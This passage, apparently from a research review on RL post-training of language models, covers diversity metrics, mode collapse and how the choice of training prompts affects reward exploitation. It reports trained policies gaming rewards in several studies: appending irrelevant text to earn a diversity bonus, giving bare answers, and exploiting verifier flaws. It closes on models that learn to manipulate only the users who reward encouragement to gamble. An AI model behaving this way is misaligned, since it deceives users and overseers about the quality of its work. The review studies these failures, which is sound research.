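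In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a model in different ways and sampled 100 answers from each version when asked to recommend a city to visit. With ordinary GRPO, the model kept recommending the same city. When they added the average pairwise distance between responses to the reward, two major cities dominated the answers. They got the widest range of cities by rewarding the determinant of the responses' similarity matrix, which is close to zero if any responses are near-copies.

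The Vendi score also deals with this problem, using the same similarities to estimate how many different responses a set contains. It equals exp(−Σ λ log λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix divided by the number of responses. Sixteen identical responses score 1 and sixteen unrelated ones score 16. In the example above, the two groups of five score 2 and the ten different stories score about 5.3. But if the embeddings of all lighthouse stories are similar because the stories share a topic, the Vendi score will also be too low. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* points out that agreement between the two scores is therefore not independent evidence.

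A natural language inference (NLI) model estimates the probability that one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. To get a diversity score, researchers subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication, average over pairs of responses, and subtract that average from 1. Responses that imply each other score near 0, unrelated responses score about 1, and contradictory responses score above 1. The score can capture disagreements that embeddings miss, such as when one response says a town should sell its lighthouse and another says it should keep it. But two copies of a story that differ only in a character's age can score higher than two unrelated stories.

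NLI also counts mistakes as variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that stopping a reasoning model from writing out its reasoning raised its NLI score on GSM8K from 0.70 to 0.87, while its embedding distance hardly changed. The model's accuracy fell by 18 per cent, and the paper attributes the higher NLI score to a greater variety of wrong answers.

Pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD) leaves wrong answers out. It comes from d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, and applies to tasks where a program can check an answer and also identify which solution it is. PCMD is the chance that two correct responses to a problem use different solutions:

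PCMD = 1 − Σ_c q_c²

where q_c is the share of correct responses that use solution c. For answers spread evenly over two solutions, PCMD is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. For a 90/10 split, it is 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. Dividing 1 by (1 − PCMD) gives an effective number of solutions, which is 2 for the even split and 1.2 for the uneven one.

Counting the different correct solutions in eight attempts is simpler, but that count rises with accuracy. A policy that is right a fifth of the time and splits its correct answers evenly between two solutions finds 1.1 solutions on average, while a policy that is always right with a 90/10 split finds 1.6, even though its answers are much more concentrated.

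Estimating PCMD requires at least two correct responses to a problem. As a policy improves, more problems meet this requirement, so PCMD estimates from before and after training can cover different sets of problems. PCMD also can't be computed for most tasks RLHF is used on, because no program can decide, for example, whether two stories about a lighthouse are essentially the same.

### SFT and RLHF on the same prompts

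Before 2023, the evidence that RLHF reduces variety came mostly from particular settings and simple word-overlap scores. Kirk and colleagues compared SFT and RLHF versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on summarising Reddit posts. They used about 120,000 posts with summaries and trained the reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons. They then trained the policy with PPO and a KL weight of 0.05.

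They also tested best-of-16 sampling, which draws 16 summaries from the SFT model and keeps the one with the highest reward model score. This method uses the reward model without updating the policy.

When each model summarised the same post 16 times, the RLHF model's summaries were much more alike than the SFT model's, by both EAD and embedding distance. The RLHF model's summaries were also generally less varied across different posts, but by a much smaller margin. The models did not differ meaningfully by NLI in either case. Best-of-16 summaries were about as varied across posts as the SFT model's, or more so, so the reward model's preferences alone don't explain the RLHF model's drop in diversity across posts. Kirk and colleagues take this drop as evidence that RLHF biases a model towards one style whatever the prompt, and believe they are the first to demonstrate this rigorously.

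When they raised the KL weight, per-prompt diversity fell further. This is hard to reconcile with the formula for the optimal policy, in which a higher KL weight moves the policy closer to the reference model. The result suggests that the policies they trained were not close to the optimum.

Their initial tests of models trained to follow general instructions found no meaningful difference in diversity. They suspected this was because the measures are suited to outputs of about a sentence. RLHF models also tend to write longer responses, which can distort the comparison.

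Kirk and colleagues did not vary the training prompts, and every prompt in the summarising task contained a Reddit post. Their results therefore do not show whether a broader set of prompts would have preserved more variety.

### Losses before reinforcement learning

A comparison between SFT and RLHF misses any variety that SFT itself removed. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* covers each stage separately, using 13 versions of a 7-billion-parameter model called Olmo 3. The 15 tasks include summarising, coding, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. The researchers sampled 16 responses to each prompt and measured only per-prompt diversity. The table shows the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's:

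| Line of models | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think line was trained on reasoning written by two other models. The Instruct line used data from a wider range of sources, but its SFT started from the Think line's SFT model, which had already lost most of its variety. Instruct's SFT then recovered a median of 40 per cent of that loss, so its −38 is the net result of two rounds of fine-tuning.

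The finished Instruct model shows a loss of 66 points compared with the base model. Only 5 of those points were lost during reinforcement learning, so the choice of RL prompts can't explain most of the loss. To judge the effect of RL prompts, a researcher would have to compare the policy just before reinforcement learning with the policy just after it.

RL prompts could still matter more than these averages suggest. On GSM8K, RLVR reduced the Instruct line's diversity by 37 per cent of the base model's level. A model that has already collapsed also has little diversity left to lose, so a small drop during RL doesn't show that the same prompts would be harmless for a more varied model. The RL stage here used verifiable rewards with no KL penalty. DPO is closer to RLHF because it learns from preferences, and it reduced the Instruct line's diversity by 23 points. DPO's own prompt set could have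 contributed to that loss.

The RL-Zero models, which went straight from the base model to RLVR, offer some evidence about how the kind of prompt affects diversity, since each was trained towards one type of goal. The instruction-following model kept 99 per cent of the base model's diversity on average, and the code model kept 88 per cent. The paper attributes the difference to the rewards, because pass-or-fail tests of code narrow the solutions more. But a reward for working code requires coding prompts, so the prompts and the reward changed together.

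Training on code may also have reduced variety on other kinds of request. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the code model's embedding distance was 0.18, compared with 0.32 for the base model. Its stories were about as varied as before, at 0.53 compared with 0.54. However, a later code model that trained for more steps scored 0.31 on Alpaca, so the effect may be specific to one run. RL-Zero models also kept their variety with some loss of quality. They solved 50 to 61 per cent of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, while the finished Think model solved 93 per cent.

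On several open-ended tasks, the wording became more varied while the meaning became less varied. For story prompts, EAD rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished Think model, but embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The Vendi score fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, which means 16 stories were only as diverse as fewer than three completely distinct ones. The paper concludes that post-trained models use varied words to express the same content.

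Part of the rise in EAD may simply be due to the low sampling temperature. The researchers sampled all models at 0.6, which favours likely words, though the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. Base models often repeat themselves at low temperatures, and EAD counts repetition within a response as well as between responses. A developer who tracked only EAD would still conclude that post-training had made the stories more varied.

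A language-model judge preferred the Think and Instruct stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. On tasks with checkable answers, some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When the researchers recalculated diversity using only correct responses, 83 per cent of the loss remained on one instruction-following test, 57 to 64 per cent on mathematics, and less than 10 per cent on one coding test.

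### Collapse among correct solutions

d'Aliberti and colleagues studied what RLVR does to the variety of correct answers. Their benchmark, ModeBench, has five kinds of problem, each with 384 training problems and 128 test problems at each of the levels they trained on. One kind asks the policy to combine numbers into a target, such as making 18 from 3, 6 and 9. Here 3 + 6 + 9 and 9 × 6 ÷ 3 are different solutions, but changing the order of the numbers in a sum does not make a new one. Another kind asks for a one-line Python function that returns a factor of each of four numbers, which often has hundreds of solutions.

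Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, was trained on each kind of problem with GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL. PCMD on the test problems fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of algorithm and problem. Before training, the model solved 73 of the 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, it did so for as few as 22. None of the test problems appeared in training, so the model's preference for certain solutions had spread to new prompts of the same kind.

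Seven large commercial models were also highly concentrated. They solved 99 per cent of problems at the first three difficulty levels, with an average PCMD of 0.23. The most varied model with fewer than 2 billion parameters had a PCMD of 0.57 but solved only 27 per cent.

Sampling more responses did not recover the missing solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the commercial models, answered each Python problem 512 times and produced fewer than 2 per cent of the possible solutions. The researchers had no pre-RLVR versions of the commercial models for comparison, so these results can't show that RLVR caused the concentration.

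d'Aliberti and colleagues attribute the collapse to the feedback loop from the previous section, in which common solutions become more common still. Their remedy saves one correct example of each solution that training finds for a prompt, then trains on the saved examples equally often, however rarely the policy now produces them.

With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, adding this to MaxRL raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by 90 per cent relative to Dr. GRPO. The effective number of solutions was 1.9 times as high. A KL penalty could also preserve variety, but on average it reduced accuracy somewhat. The prompts were the same throughout, so these gains came from the algorithm.

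ModeBench requires executable answers without written reasoning, so its results do not show whether the reasoning behind those answers also becomes less varied.

### Measuring exploitation

The most direct sign of exploitation is a growing gap between the proxy reward and the true reward. The two usually have different scales, so the difference between them means little. Researchers track both during training and look for the point where the proxy reward keeps rising but the true reward stops improving. For example, the average reward-model score might rise from 2 to 4 while the rate at which readers prefer the policy's stories to the SFT model's rises from 50 to 62 per cent. If the score then rises to 6 but the preference rate falls to 45 per cent, the second increase in score did not reflect a real improvement.

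Detecting a decline in quality during training requires some estimate of the true reward. *Evaluation Blindness* points out that without one, the decline is discovered only in a review after release.

An average over prompts can also hide the gap. Suppose a tenth of the test prompts ask for fiction, and readers prefer the policy's responses 20 per cent of the time on those prompts and 60 per cent of the time on the rest. The overall figure is 56 per cent, so the policy appears to have improved even though it has become much worse at fiction. To link exploitation to the choice of training prompts, researchers need to report both rewards separately for each kind of prompt.

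Reading the responses with the highest proxy scores is also a good way to discover unexpected tricks, such as padding a story with descriptions of the sea, because any trick that earns a lot of reward will be common among those responses. But the responses that any imperfect reward model scores highest will include some it overrated by chance, so a high rate of overrated responses doesn't by itself show that training caused exploitation. A fairer check would select responses from the SFT model in the same way and compare how often readers disagree with the scores in the two sets.

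Testing on new kinds of prompts shows whether an improvement or a reward exploit extends beyond the training prompts. Kirk and colleagues tested their summarising models on news articles as well as Reddit posts, using GPT-4 as the judge after checking that its choices were a good proxy for human ones. All the models did worse on news. The drop was about the same for the RLHF and SFT models, and the RLHF model still did better. In a separate test of instruction-following models, RLHF generalised much better than SFT to requests with several steps.

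These results are some evidence against severe exploitation, though Kirk and colleagues had chosen their KL weight partly to avoid it.

A policy can do worse on new prompts because the reward model scores its outputs inaccurately or because the policy itself generalises badly. Kirk and colleagues used two comparisons to tell these causes apart. Their reward model agreed with human preferences 75.8 per cent of the time on Reddit summaries and 71.6 per cent on news, where people also agree less with one another. Best-of-16, which uses the reward model to choose among 16 SFT outputs, lost no more quality on news than the SFT model did. They concluded that the reward model had generalised well and that the drop in best-of-16's quality came from the SFT model.

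However, GPT-4 can be a biased judge. If it and the reward model both give higher scores to longer responses, the proxy and the supposed true reward will rise together even as the responses become too long for readers.

### Exploiting a reward for diversity

If a developer adds a diversity score to the reward to increase diversity, the policy can exploit that score too. Chen and colleagues found this when they trained a model on GSM8K with one reward for correct final answers and another for diversity. The model learned to give the correct answer first and then add random or irrelevant text, which made its responses different enough to earn the diversity reward.

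This worked because of how their diversity score is calculated. For two responses with cosine similarity s, the score is log(4 − s²). Two identical solutions have a similarity of 1, so they score 1.10. If unrelated text after the answers lowers the similarity to 0.2, the score rises to 1.38 while the reward for correctness stays the same. The trick would also raise distinct-n and the Vendi score. It would not affect PCMD if the program identified a solution by its calculation and ignored any text after it.

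A higher diversity score can accompany worse results even without such an obvious trick. Chen and colleagues also tested a method called GRPO-likelihood on GSM8K. Its distinct-4 score was 0.86, compared with 0.32 for ordinary GRPO, but its score for the best of ten attempts was 80.4, compared with 87.9.

To stop the model from adding random text, Chen and colleagues replaced the check on the final answer with a reward model that scored the whole response. With this reward, their method raised the best-of-ten score to 91.2 and barely changed the single-attempt score. But they list the need for a reward model as a limitation, because many reasoning tasks use only a check on the answer. A reward model also has its own flaws, which the policy can exploit.

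## Experiments that change which prompts are trained on

Most experiments on prompt sets report only accuracy or benchmark scores. Shen and colleagues at ByteDance changed the prompts in an RLHF run and reported on both reward exploitation and the variety of responses, so their experiment is the closest to a direct test of how prompt choice affects them.

### A larger prompt set that did not help

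Shen and colleagues already had one million prompts from public sources and human annotators. They collected five million more, mostly from open sources, covering mathematics, coding, instruction following and creative writing. They trained two models, of about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters, with PPO.

Using all six million prompts did not improve the smaller model's overall test score, which was 37.7 with both the original and the enlarged set. During training on the enlarged set, the score peaked at around step 3,500 and then fell.

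To find out why, they examined the rewards on the new prompts. Their main reward model compares each response with a reference answer and gives a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the two are equally good. For a reasoning task, the reference is a known correct answer. For a story, another reward model picks the reference from several attempts by the SFT model.

The policy scored above 0.5 on about 90 per cent of the new prompts, so it appeared to have beaten the reference on them. But when the researchers read the high-scoring outputs, they found that many exploited the reward and were worse than the reference. Exploitation was more frequent and more severe at higher scores.

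Together, these two observations make a good case that the policy was exploiting the reward on many of the new prompts. Neither would be enough alone, because an improved policy should often beat the SFT model's best attempt, and some of the highest scores will always be lucky. But Shen and colleagues don't say how many outputs they read or what share of them exploited the reward. They also report this analysis only for the new prompts, so it doesn't show that the original million were any better.

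### Keeping the prompts with the lowest scores

Their response was to keep only the new prompts on which the policy scored badly. They call the method Pre-PPO, and it has four steps:

1. The reward model scores the smaller model's responses to the new prompts.
2. The researchers normalise the scores within each domain, such as mathematics or creative writing.
3. They keep the 10 per cent of new prompts with the lowest normalised scores, or about half a million.
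4. They add these to the original million and train the policy again.

The normalisation is necessary because some domains get higher scores than others. Suppose stories average 0.8 and mathematics problems average 0.6. Without normalisation, the lowest tenth would be almost all mathematics problems. Normalising the scores means that a story prompt scoring 0.65 can count as low, even though a mathematics problem with the same score would not.

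Shen and colleagues reason that prompts with low scores are harder to learn from and less open to exploitation. To save computation, they trained the larger model on the prompts that were difficult for the smaller model, rather than repeating the selection.

They also changed the order of training, starting the policy on coding prompts alone, then adding a growing share of mathematics, and finally training on the full mix. Coding comes first because unit tests are hard to exploit. In their runs, test scores rose throughout training on tasks with program-checked answers. On tasks where the reward model could consult a correct answer, scores rose until about step 2,800. On tasks where it had only the SFT model's best attempt, scores rose until about step 2,100 and then declined. Putting the easily exploited tasks later lets the policy learn coding and mathematics before that decline begins.

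With both changes, the smaller model's overall score rose from 37.7 to 38.8 on the first test set and from 23.9 to 25.1 on a harder one. The larger model's score rose from 49.7 to 50.8 on the first set and from 34.0 to 35.4 on the harder one. The biggest gains were in science, mathematics and coding. On the harder set, the larger model gained 3.9 points in science and mathematics but only 0.1 in instruction following.

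The harder test set is more trustworthy than the first, because the researchers used the first to choose the best checkpoint from each run. But the two sets share some prompts, so the harder one isn't fully independent.

People also judged the larger model's responses:

| Skill | Original prompts | Both changes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 63.3 | 66.1 | 0.41 |
| Science and mathematics | 76.7 | 80.6 | 0.04 |
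| Instruction following | 46.7 | 48.3 | 0.39 |
| Creative tasks | 52.1 | 54.6 | 0.09 |
| Coding | 67.2 | 71.0 | 0.12 |
| Overall | 64.4 | 67.6 | 0.01 |

The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the two methods were equally good. The overall gain is fairly convincing, but the result for science and mathematics is less so. With five skills tested, there is about a 23 per cent chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 by luck, assuming the tests are independent.

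The human scores matter because a policy can't raise them just by exploiting the reward model. Exploitation should have done the most damage on creative tasks, where the gain was 2.5 points (p = 0.09). This is suggestive, but it could be chance.

### What the ablations isolate

Shen and colleagues also tested the two changes separately. With Pre-PPO alone, the smaller model did about as well as the baseline for 2,000 steps, then kept improving until step 4,000, while the baseline levelled off. With only the early emphasis on coding and mathematics, the coding score passed the baseline's plateau within 1,000 steps.

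For the larger model on the harder test, selecting prompts with Pre-PPO alone raised the overall score from 34.0 to 35.1, and changing their order as well raised it to 35.4. Selection therefore accounts for most of the overall gain, while the order mainly helped coding, science and mathematics. The scores for individual skills need some caution because a few of the printed differences don't match them. For knowledge, the table lists a gain of 1.1, but the score rises only from 45.6 to 45.7.

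Exploitation usually hurts a run in its later stages, so Pre-PPO's late advantage suggests that it reduced exploitation. But this is an inference from test scores. Counting exploitative responses under each prompt set could have confirmed it.

They then kept more of the new prompts. Performance was noticeably worse with 20 or 50 per cent than with 10 per cent, and they conclude that good prompts are scarce. However, keeping more prompts both raises the average score of the added prompts and dilutes the original set. The original million prompts fall from two-thirds of the training prompts at 10 per cent to less than a third at 50 per cent. If the original prompts were better than the new ones, performance would fall in the same way even if low-scoring prompts had no special value.

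The ablations lack a control run that adds a random half million of the new prompts to the original million. The gain from Pre-PPO could therefore come from adding a modest number of new prompts, regardless of their scores. The run on all six million prompts doesn't rule this out because it added ten times as many.

In another ablation, Shen and colleagues put back the mathematics and logic prompts that Pre-PPO had excluded, and overall performance improved slightly. High-scoring prompts therefore seem to have been harmless where the reward model had access to a correct answer. Shen and colleagues conclude that the damage came from creative writing and role-play, where it did not have one. This is better evidence for exploitation than the main comparison, because the harm appears only where the reward is weak. Training on a random subset of the creative prompts would still be a useful check.

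It is also unclear what a low score means. The policy's story about a lighthouse keeper might score badly for any of these reasons:

- The request is difficult, and the policy writes a poor story.
- The SFT model's best attempt happened to be excellent.
- The request is vague, and the policy took it differently from the reference.
- The reward model underrates a good story, perhaps because it dislikes ghosts.

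Some mathematics problems may have wrong reference answers. A policy that solves such a problem correctly gets a low score every time, so Pre-PPO would tend to keep the problem, and training would push the policy towards the wrong answer. Reading a sample of the lowest-scoring tenth of prompts would show how common these cases are.

### Variety under the selected prompts

The combined method also produced responses with higher entropy than the baseline on creative writing and role-play, and lower entropy on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. Shen and colleagues conclude that removing certain creative prompts slows the loss of variety.

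Their explanation depends on how much responses to the same prompt differ. They collected five responses to each prompt and recorded the largest edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other) between any two. On creative tasks, high scores tended to accompany large distances, so Pre-PPO mostly discarded the prompts with the most dissimilar responses. The reward model also gave widely separated scores to dissimilar responses on these tasks, but nearly the same score to similar ones.

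This fits the theory that widely spread scores push a policy harder towards its most likely answers. If a request produces a ghost story, a comedy and a letter, their scores may be far apart, and training then favours one of the three. Dropping such requests would slow mode collapse, but it would also mean that Pre-PPO preserves variety by leaving out the creative prompts that produce the most varied answers.

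But the entropy comparison is between the baseline and the combined method, and the change in prompt order could produce the same pattern without any prompt selection. At any given step, a policy that begins with coding has had fewer updates on stories, so its stories should still be closer to the varied ones it started with. It has also had more updates on coding and mathematics, so its entropy there should be lower. Separating the two effects would require measuring entropy in a run with Pre-PPO alone.

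If the entropy figures come from training rollouts, they are also hard to compare, because the two policies were answering different prompts. Higher entropy on creative tasks may only mean less predictable wording. The experiment therefore gives reasonable evidence that prompt selection affects exploitation but much weaker evidence that it affects variety.

### The number of prompts

An earlier comparison, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), also found that extra prompts brought little general benefit. It started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, and varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the training prompts. Changing the prompts had the smallest effect. Using prompts closer to the test improved mathematics performance but had little or no effect on the average of 11 benchmarks.

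Those benchmarks covered factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. Ivison and colleagues did not set out to measure reward exploitation or variety, so a prompt set that left the average score unchanged could still have made the responses more alike.

They also compared 14 preference datasets, this time using DPO, and found much larger effects. Training on 2024 data from Chatbot Arena, a site where volunteers compare chatbots, cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. They suggest this happened because the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic responses. But changing the dataset changes the prompts, the responses and people's choices together, so this drop can't be attributed to the prompts.

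RLVR can work with a single prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, in separate runs on one problem each. They copied the problem 128 times to fill each batch and sampled eight responses to each copy, for a total of 1,024 rollouts per step.

Training on only one of these problems raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent. Training on 1,209 problems, including this one, gave the same accuracy, and training on two problems gave 74.8 per cent.

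Another problem that worked well, about the force of wind on a sail, was not hard. The starting model already completed every step with high probability except the last, which was to calculate the cube root of 2,048. The answer key gives 12.8, but the correct figure is 12.699. Training on this prompt alone still improved the policy on other problems, despite the slightly wrong reward.

To choose candidates, Wang and colleagues first trained on the whole set and ranked the problems by how much the policy's accuracy on each varied during training. The ranking mattered little. Training on almost every problem they tried alone raised MATH500 accuracy by 30 points or more, apart from two on which the model rarely got any reward. Training on a problem from one branch of mathematics also improved accuracy in the others.

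Training on one mathematics problem also helped with general science questions. On the easier part of ARC, a multiple-choice test, the model scored 48.0 per cent before training, 55.8 per cent after training on the problem that gave 73.6 per cent on MATH500, and 42.2 per cent after training on the 1,209 problems.

Before step 100, the policy was already answering its training problem correctly almost every time, but its test scores kept rising for more than a thousand steps. Eventually its reasoning on that problem turned into long multilingual gibberish with the correct calculation mixed in. For the sail problem, this happened after about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million rollouts. The program checked only the final answer, so the gibberish didn't lower the reward. On test problems, the policy's reasoning stayed readable and accurate.

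So damage on a heavily used prompt does not always spread to other prompts. A developer who read only the training rollouts would have thought this policy was much worse than it was.

The result provides little evidence about mode collapse, because Wang and colleagues mainly measured accuracy. Their training also included a small entropy bonus and a small KL penalty, which both help preserve variety. The entropy bonus alone, with no reward for correct answers, raised MATH500 accuracy by 27.4 points. They also found that, with some problems, much of the gain may come from learning to format answers properly. A single prompt can probably bring out an ability the model already has, but that doesn't necessarily mean it can teach the model much.

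*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the approach to other subjects. Training on one well-chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and an artificial problem that combined several subjects did better than any single natural one. This paper also measured performance on reasoning tests.

None of these single-prompt results shows that one prompt would be enough for ordinary RLHF. Over a million attempts at the lighthouse story, the policy would have many chances to find whatever the reward model scores too highly in such stories, and no training on other prompts would offset any habit it picked up.

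### The difficulty of the prompts

A prompt's difficulty affects exploitation because it changes the share of rewarded responses that are valid solutions. Suppose 1 per cent of a policy's responses to a problem are lucky guesses that reach the right answer. If another 50 per cent are valid solutions, lucky guesses make up about 2 per cent of the rewarded responses. If only 0.1 per cent are valid solutions, lucky guesses make up about 91 per cent, so training mostly teaches the policy to guess.

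GRPO makes this worse because it gives a correct response a higher score when fewer responses to the same prompt are correct. If four of eight responses are correct, each correct one gets an adjusted score of +1. If only one is correct, it gets about +2.6, whether the model reached the answer by reasoning or by luck.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested the effect of difficulty by separately training two small mathematics models on easy, medium and hard problems. A problem counted as hard if the starting model failed all eight attempts at it. The paper excluded problems that the model always solved or never solved, since they give no useful signal.

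Training on medium-difficulty problems improved accuracy most, easy problems gave smaller but steady gains, and hard problems helped least. Adding the hard problems to a mix of easy and medium ones made the policy worse.

The paper then reports training runs that each used a single problem, with ten problems drawn from each group. Training on an easy or medium problem usually preserved or improved accuracy on other problems. Some hard problems also helped, but many caused a sharp drop in accuracy, sometimes to below that of the starting model. This limits the one-example result, since training on a single problem can do harm if the policy almost never solves it properly.

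Some of the rewarded responses explain the drop. On one geometry problem that required using a pair of parallel lines, a right angle and a 130-degree angle, the policy wrote only the final answer, 40, and got full reward. In a representative run, the policy earned a high reward on the hard problem only after moving much further from the reference model than it did on easier problems. The experiment measured accuracy, KL divergence and reward. Its evidence for shortcuts comes from reading responses, so it shows that exploitation occurred but not how often.

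*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* also made the hard problems easier without changing their subject. It replaced a number in the question with an unknown, supplied the original answer, and asked for the missing number. With these versions, accuracy on the Minerva science and mathematics questions rose from 15.8 to 26.5 per cent, slightly above the result for the full training set. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, it rose from 3.3 to 13.3 per cent, but this is a rise from only one correct answer to four out of 30. Each original problem could produce several new ones, so the number of prompts changed along with the difficulty.

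The ByteDance experiment supports training on prompts that are difficult for the policy, while this one is evidence against it. The difference probably comes from the reward. Shen and colleagues gave most responses a graded score, so a policy could learn from a low-scoring prompt by improving a little at a time. With a right-or-wrong reward, the policy learns nothing from a very hard prompt until a response is marked correct, and that response may be a fluke. Overly difficult examples can hinder training even with preference data, as Gao and others (2025) found in a DPO experiment that Shen and colleagues cite.

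The problem difficulty that is best for accuracy can also differ from the one that is best for variety. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) trained policies on only easy or only hard problems for 512 steps and measured pass@128, the share of problems that a policy solves at least once in 128 attempts. Training on easy problems lowered pass@128, while training on hard problems raised it, even though accuracy on those hard problems improved little.

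A falling pass@128 means that the policy no longer finds some solutions it used to find occasionally. This is the most direct evidence here that prompt difficulty can contribute to collapse. It is plausible because most of the rewarded responses to an easy problem use methods the policy already favours. But pass@128 depends on ability as well as variety, so its rise after training on hard problems doesn't necessarily mean that the policy used a wider range of methods. With longer training on hard problems, the policy also began to fail easy ones it had previously solved.

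Several other papers from 2026 record exploitation or entropy on hard tasks without isolating the effect of the training prompts. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) measured how often models trained with RLVR exploited flaws in the checking program instead of working out a general rule. These shortcuts were more common when tasks were more complex and when models used more computation to answer. The paper also reports that the training signal can directly cause the behaviour. But it compared complexity across test tasks, so it doesn't show that complex training prompts cause more exploitation.

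*POPE* (2026) shows that raising entropy can make a policy more random without making it better at finding solutions. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model on hard problems and added an incentive to try less likely tokens. Entropy rose sharply early in the run and did not come back down, but the share of problems with no correct answer in eight attempts stayed close to that of ordinary training. Adding easy problems did not solve this either, because what the policy learned on them did not guide it on the hard ones.

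Where a response is uncertain may matter more than how uncertain it is. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) studied wrong responses to problems that the policy had not yet solved in training. These responses were more uncertain near the beginning for problems that the policy later solved than for problems it never solved. A developer could perhaps use this pattern to decide which hard prompts to keep. The paper instead uses differences among wrong responses to give them graded scores, which changes the training signal but not the prompt set.

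### Prompts from a single domain

A prompt set may also cover too few subjects. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports an OpenAI test of how far training in one subject affects behaviour in others. The researchers replaced 5 per cent of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. They trained a baseline model on only the ordinary data, with the same amount of computation.

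A language model wrote the conversations from descriptions of 15 traits and 12 domains, including health, law and engineering. Honesty in a health conversation might mean correcting an unsupported medical claim. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response, so the reward depended on the situation.

The model trained on conversations from every domain beat the baseline on 44 of 53 tests of alignment, safety and health. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. The model was statistically significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on 3.

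In another run, all the added conversations were about health. That model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests on other subjects, with an average gain of 11.3 points. On coding tasks designed to be impossible, its score for avoiding reward exploitation rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. A score for general misalignment also improved, but that improvement could be due to chance.

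The researchers also did the reverse and left out every conversation about health and science. The resulting model still improved on health and mental-health tests, including some that used criteria written by doctors.

These two runs suggest that what a policy learns in one subject can spread to very different ones. In the earlier example with shared parameters, this would mean that a large part of the behaviour is common to health and coding. The health-only average doesn't show that a narrow prompt set works better than a broad one, though, because the two averages come from different tests. The error bars reflect variation between test samples, so they don't show how much the results would change if OpenAI repeated the training.

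To help separate the effect of the prompts from that of the reward, Jagadeesh and colleagues did a control run that used the same conversations from every domain but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. The resulting model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model trained with the original reward improved significantly on seven. The new prompts were therefore not enough to produce the improvement.

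This also matters for the ByteDance result, because if a prompt's effect depends on which responses the reward model scores highly, no prompt is inherently good or bad for training. A set of fiction prompts may be harmless with one reward model but cause exploitation with another that scores padding too highly.

If good behaviour can spread from health to coding, a habit learned from a flawed reward may spread as well, and leaving prompts out of training may then give a developer less protection against it. Earlier work on emergent misalignment, which Jagadeesh and colleagues cite, found that models trained on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also behaved badly in unrelated settings.

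In theory, broad coverage can still keep such a habit from spreading. The OpenAI runs don't test this, since they include or leave out only 5 per cent of the data and always keep the rest. They do show that a developer can have some effect on every subject without including them all.

The trained model's average score also fell less than the baseline's when the researchers put instructions to give bad medical guidance in front of health conversations. The baseline's score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. Instructions to give careful guidance helped both models by about the same amount. So the training made the model harder to steer towards harm but no less responsive to useful instructions.

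Jagadeesh and colleagues did not measure variety, but they found that refusals rose from 13.2 to 23.9 per cent on the alignment tests and from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent in everyday conversations. Refusals tend to resemble one another, so a policy that refuses more requests may become less varied across prompts even as it exploits its reward less. Refusals don't explain the better scores, because the model also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered.

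On OpenAI's alignment blog, Jagadeesh and colleagues add that the transfer from health to other subjects initially surprised them. They also noticed that OpenAI models trained on a lot of health data do especially well on held-out tests of alignment and safety. This is weaker evidence than the controlled runs, since those models probably differ in other ways too.

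## Experiments in which the prompt reveals when exploitation pays

If some prompts contain a sign that the feedback is easy to exploit, a policy can learn to exploit it only on those prompts and still answer the others as well as before.

Suppose people ask a chatbot whether they should keep gambling, then rate its answer from 1 to 10. Those who want permission give 8 to encouragement and 5 to honest advice to stop. The rest give 3 to encouragement and 7 to honest advice. If 2 per cent want permission and the chatbot can't tell who they are, encouraging everyone earns an average of 3.1 and honest advice earns 6.96. Honest advice earns more until people who want permission make up more than 57 per cent of users.

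If the prompt reveals which users want permission, the best policy encourages only those users and gets an average reward of 7.02. Doing so increases reward however few of these users there are. The average rises by only 0.06, so the change would hardly show in the overall reward curve. But reward on those users' prompts rises by 3 points, and an algorithm such as GRPO, which compares responses to the same prompt, learns from the full difference.

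### Targeting gameable users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues started this line of work with an experiment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already had safety training, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which makes responses marked good more probable and those marked bad less probable, without needing two responses to the same prompt.

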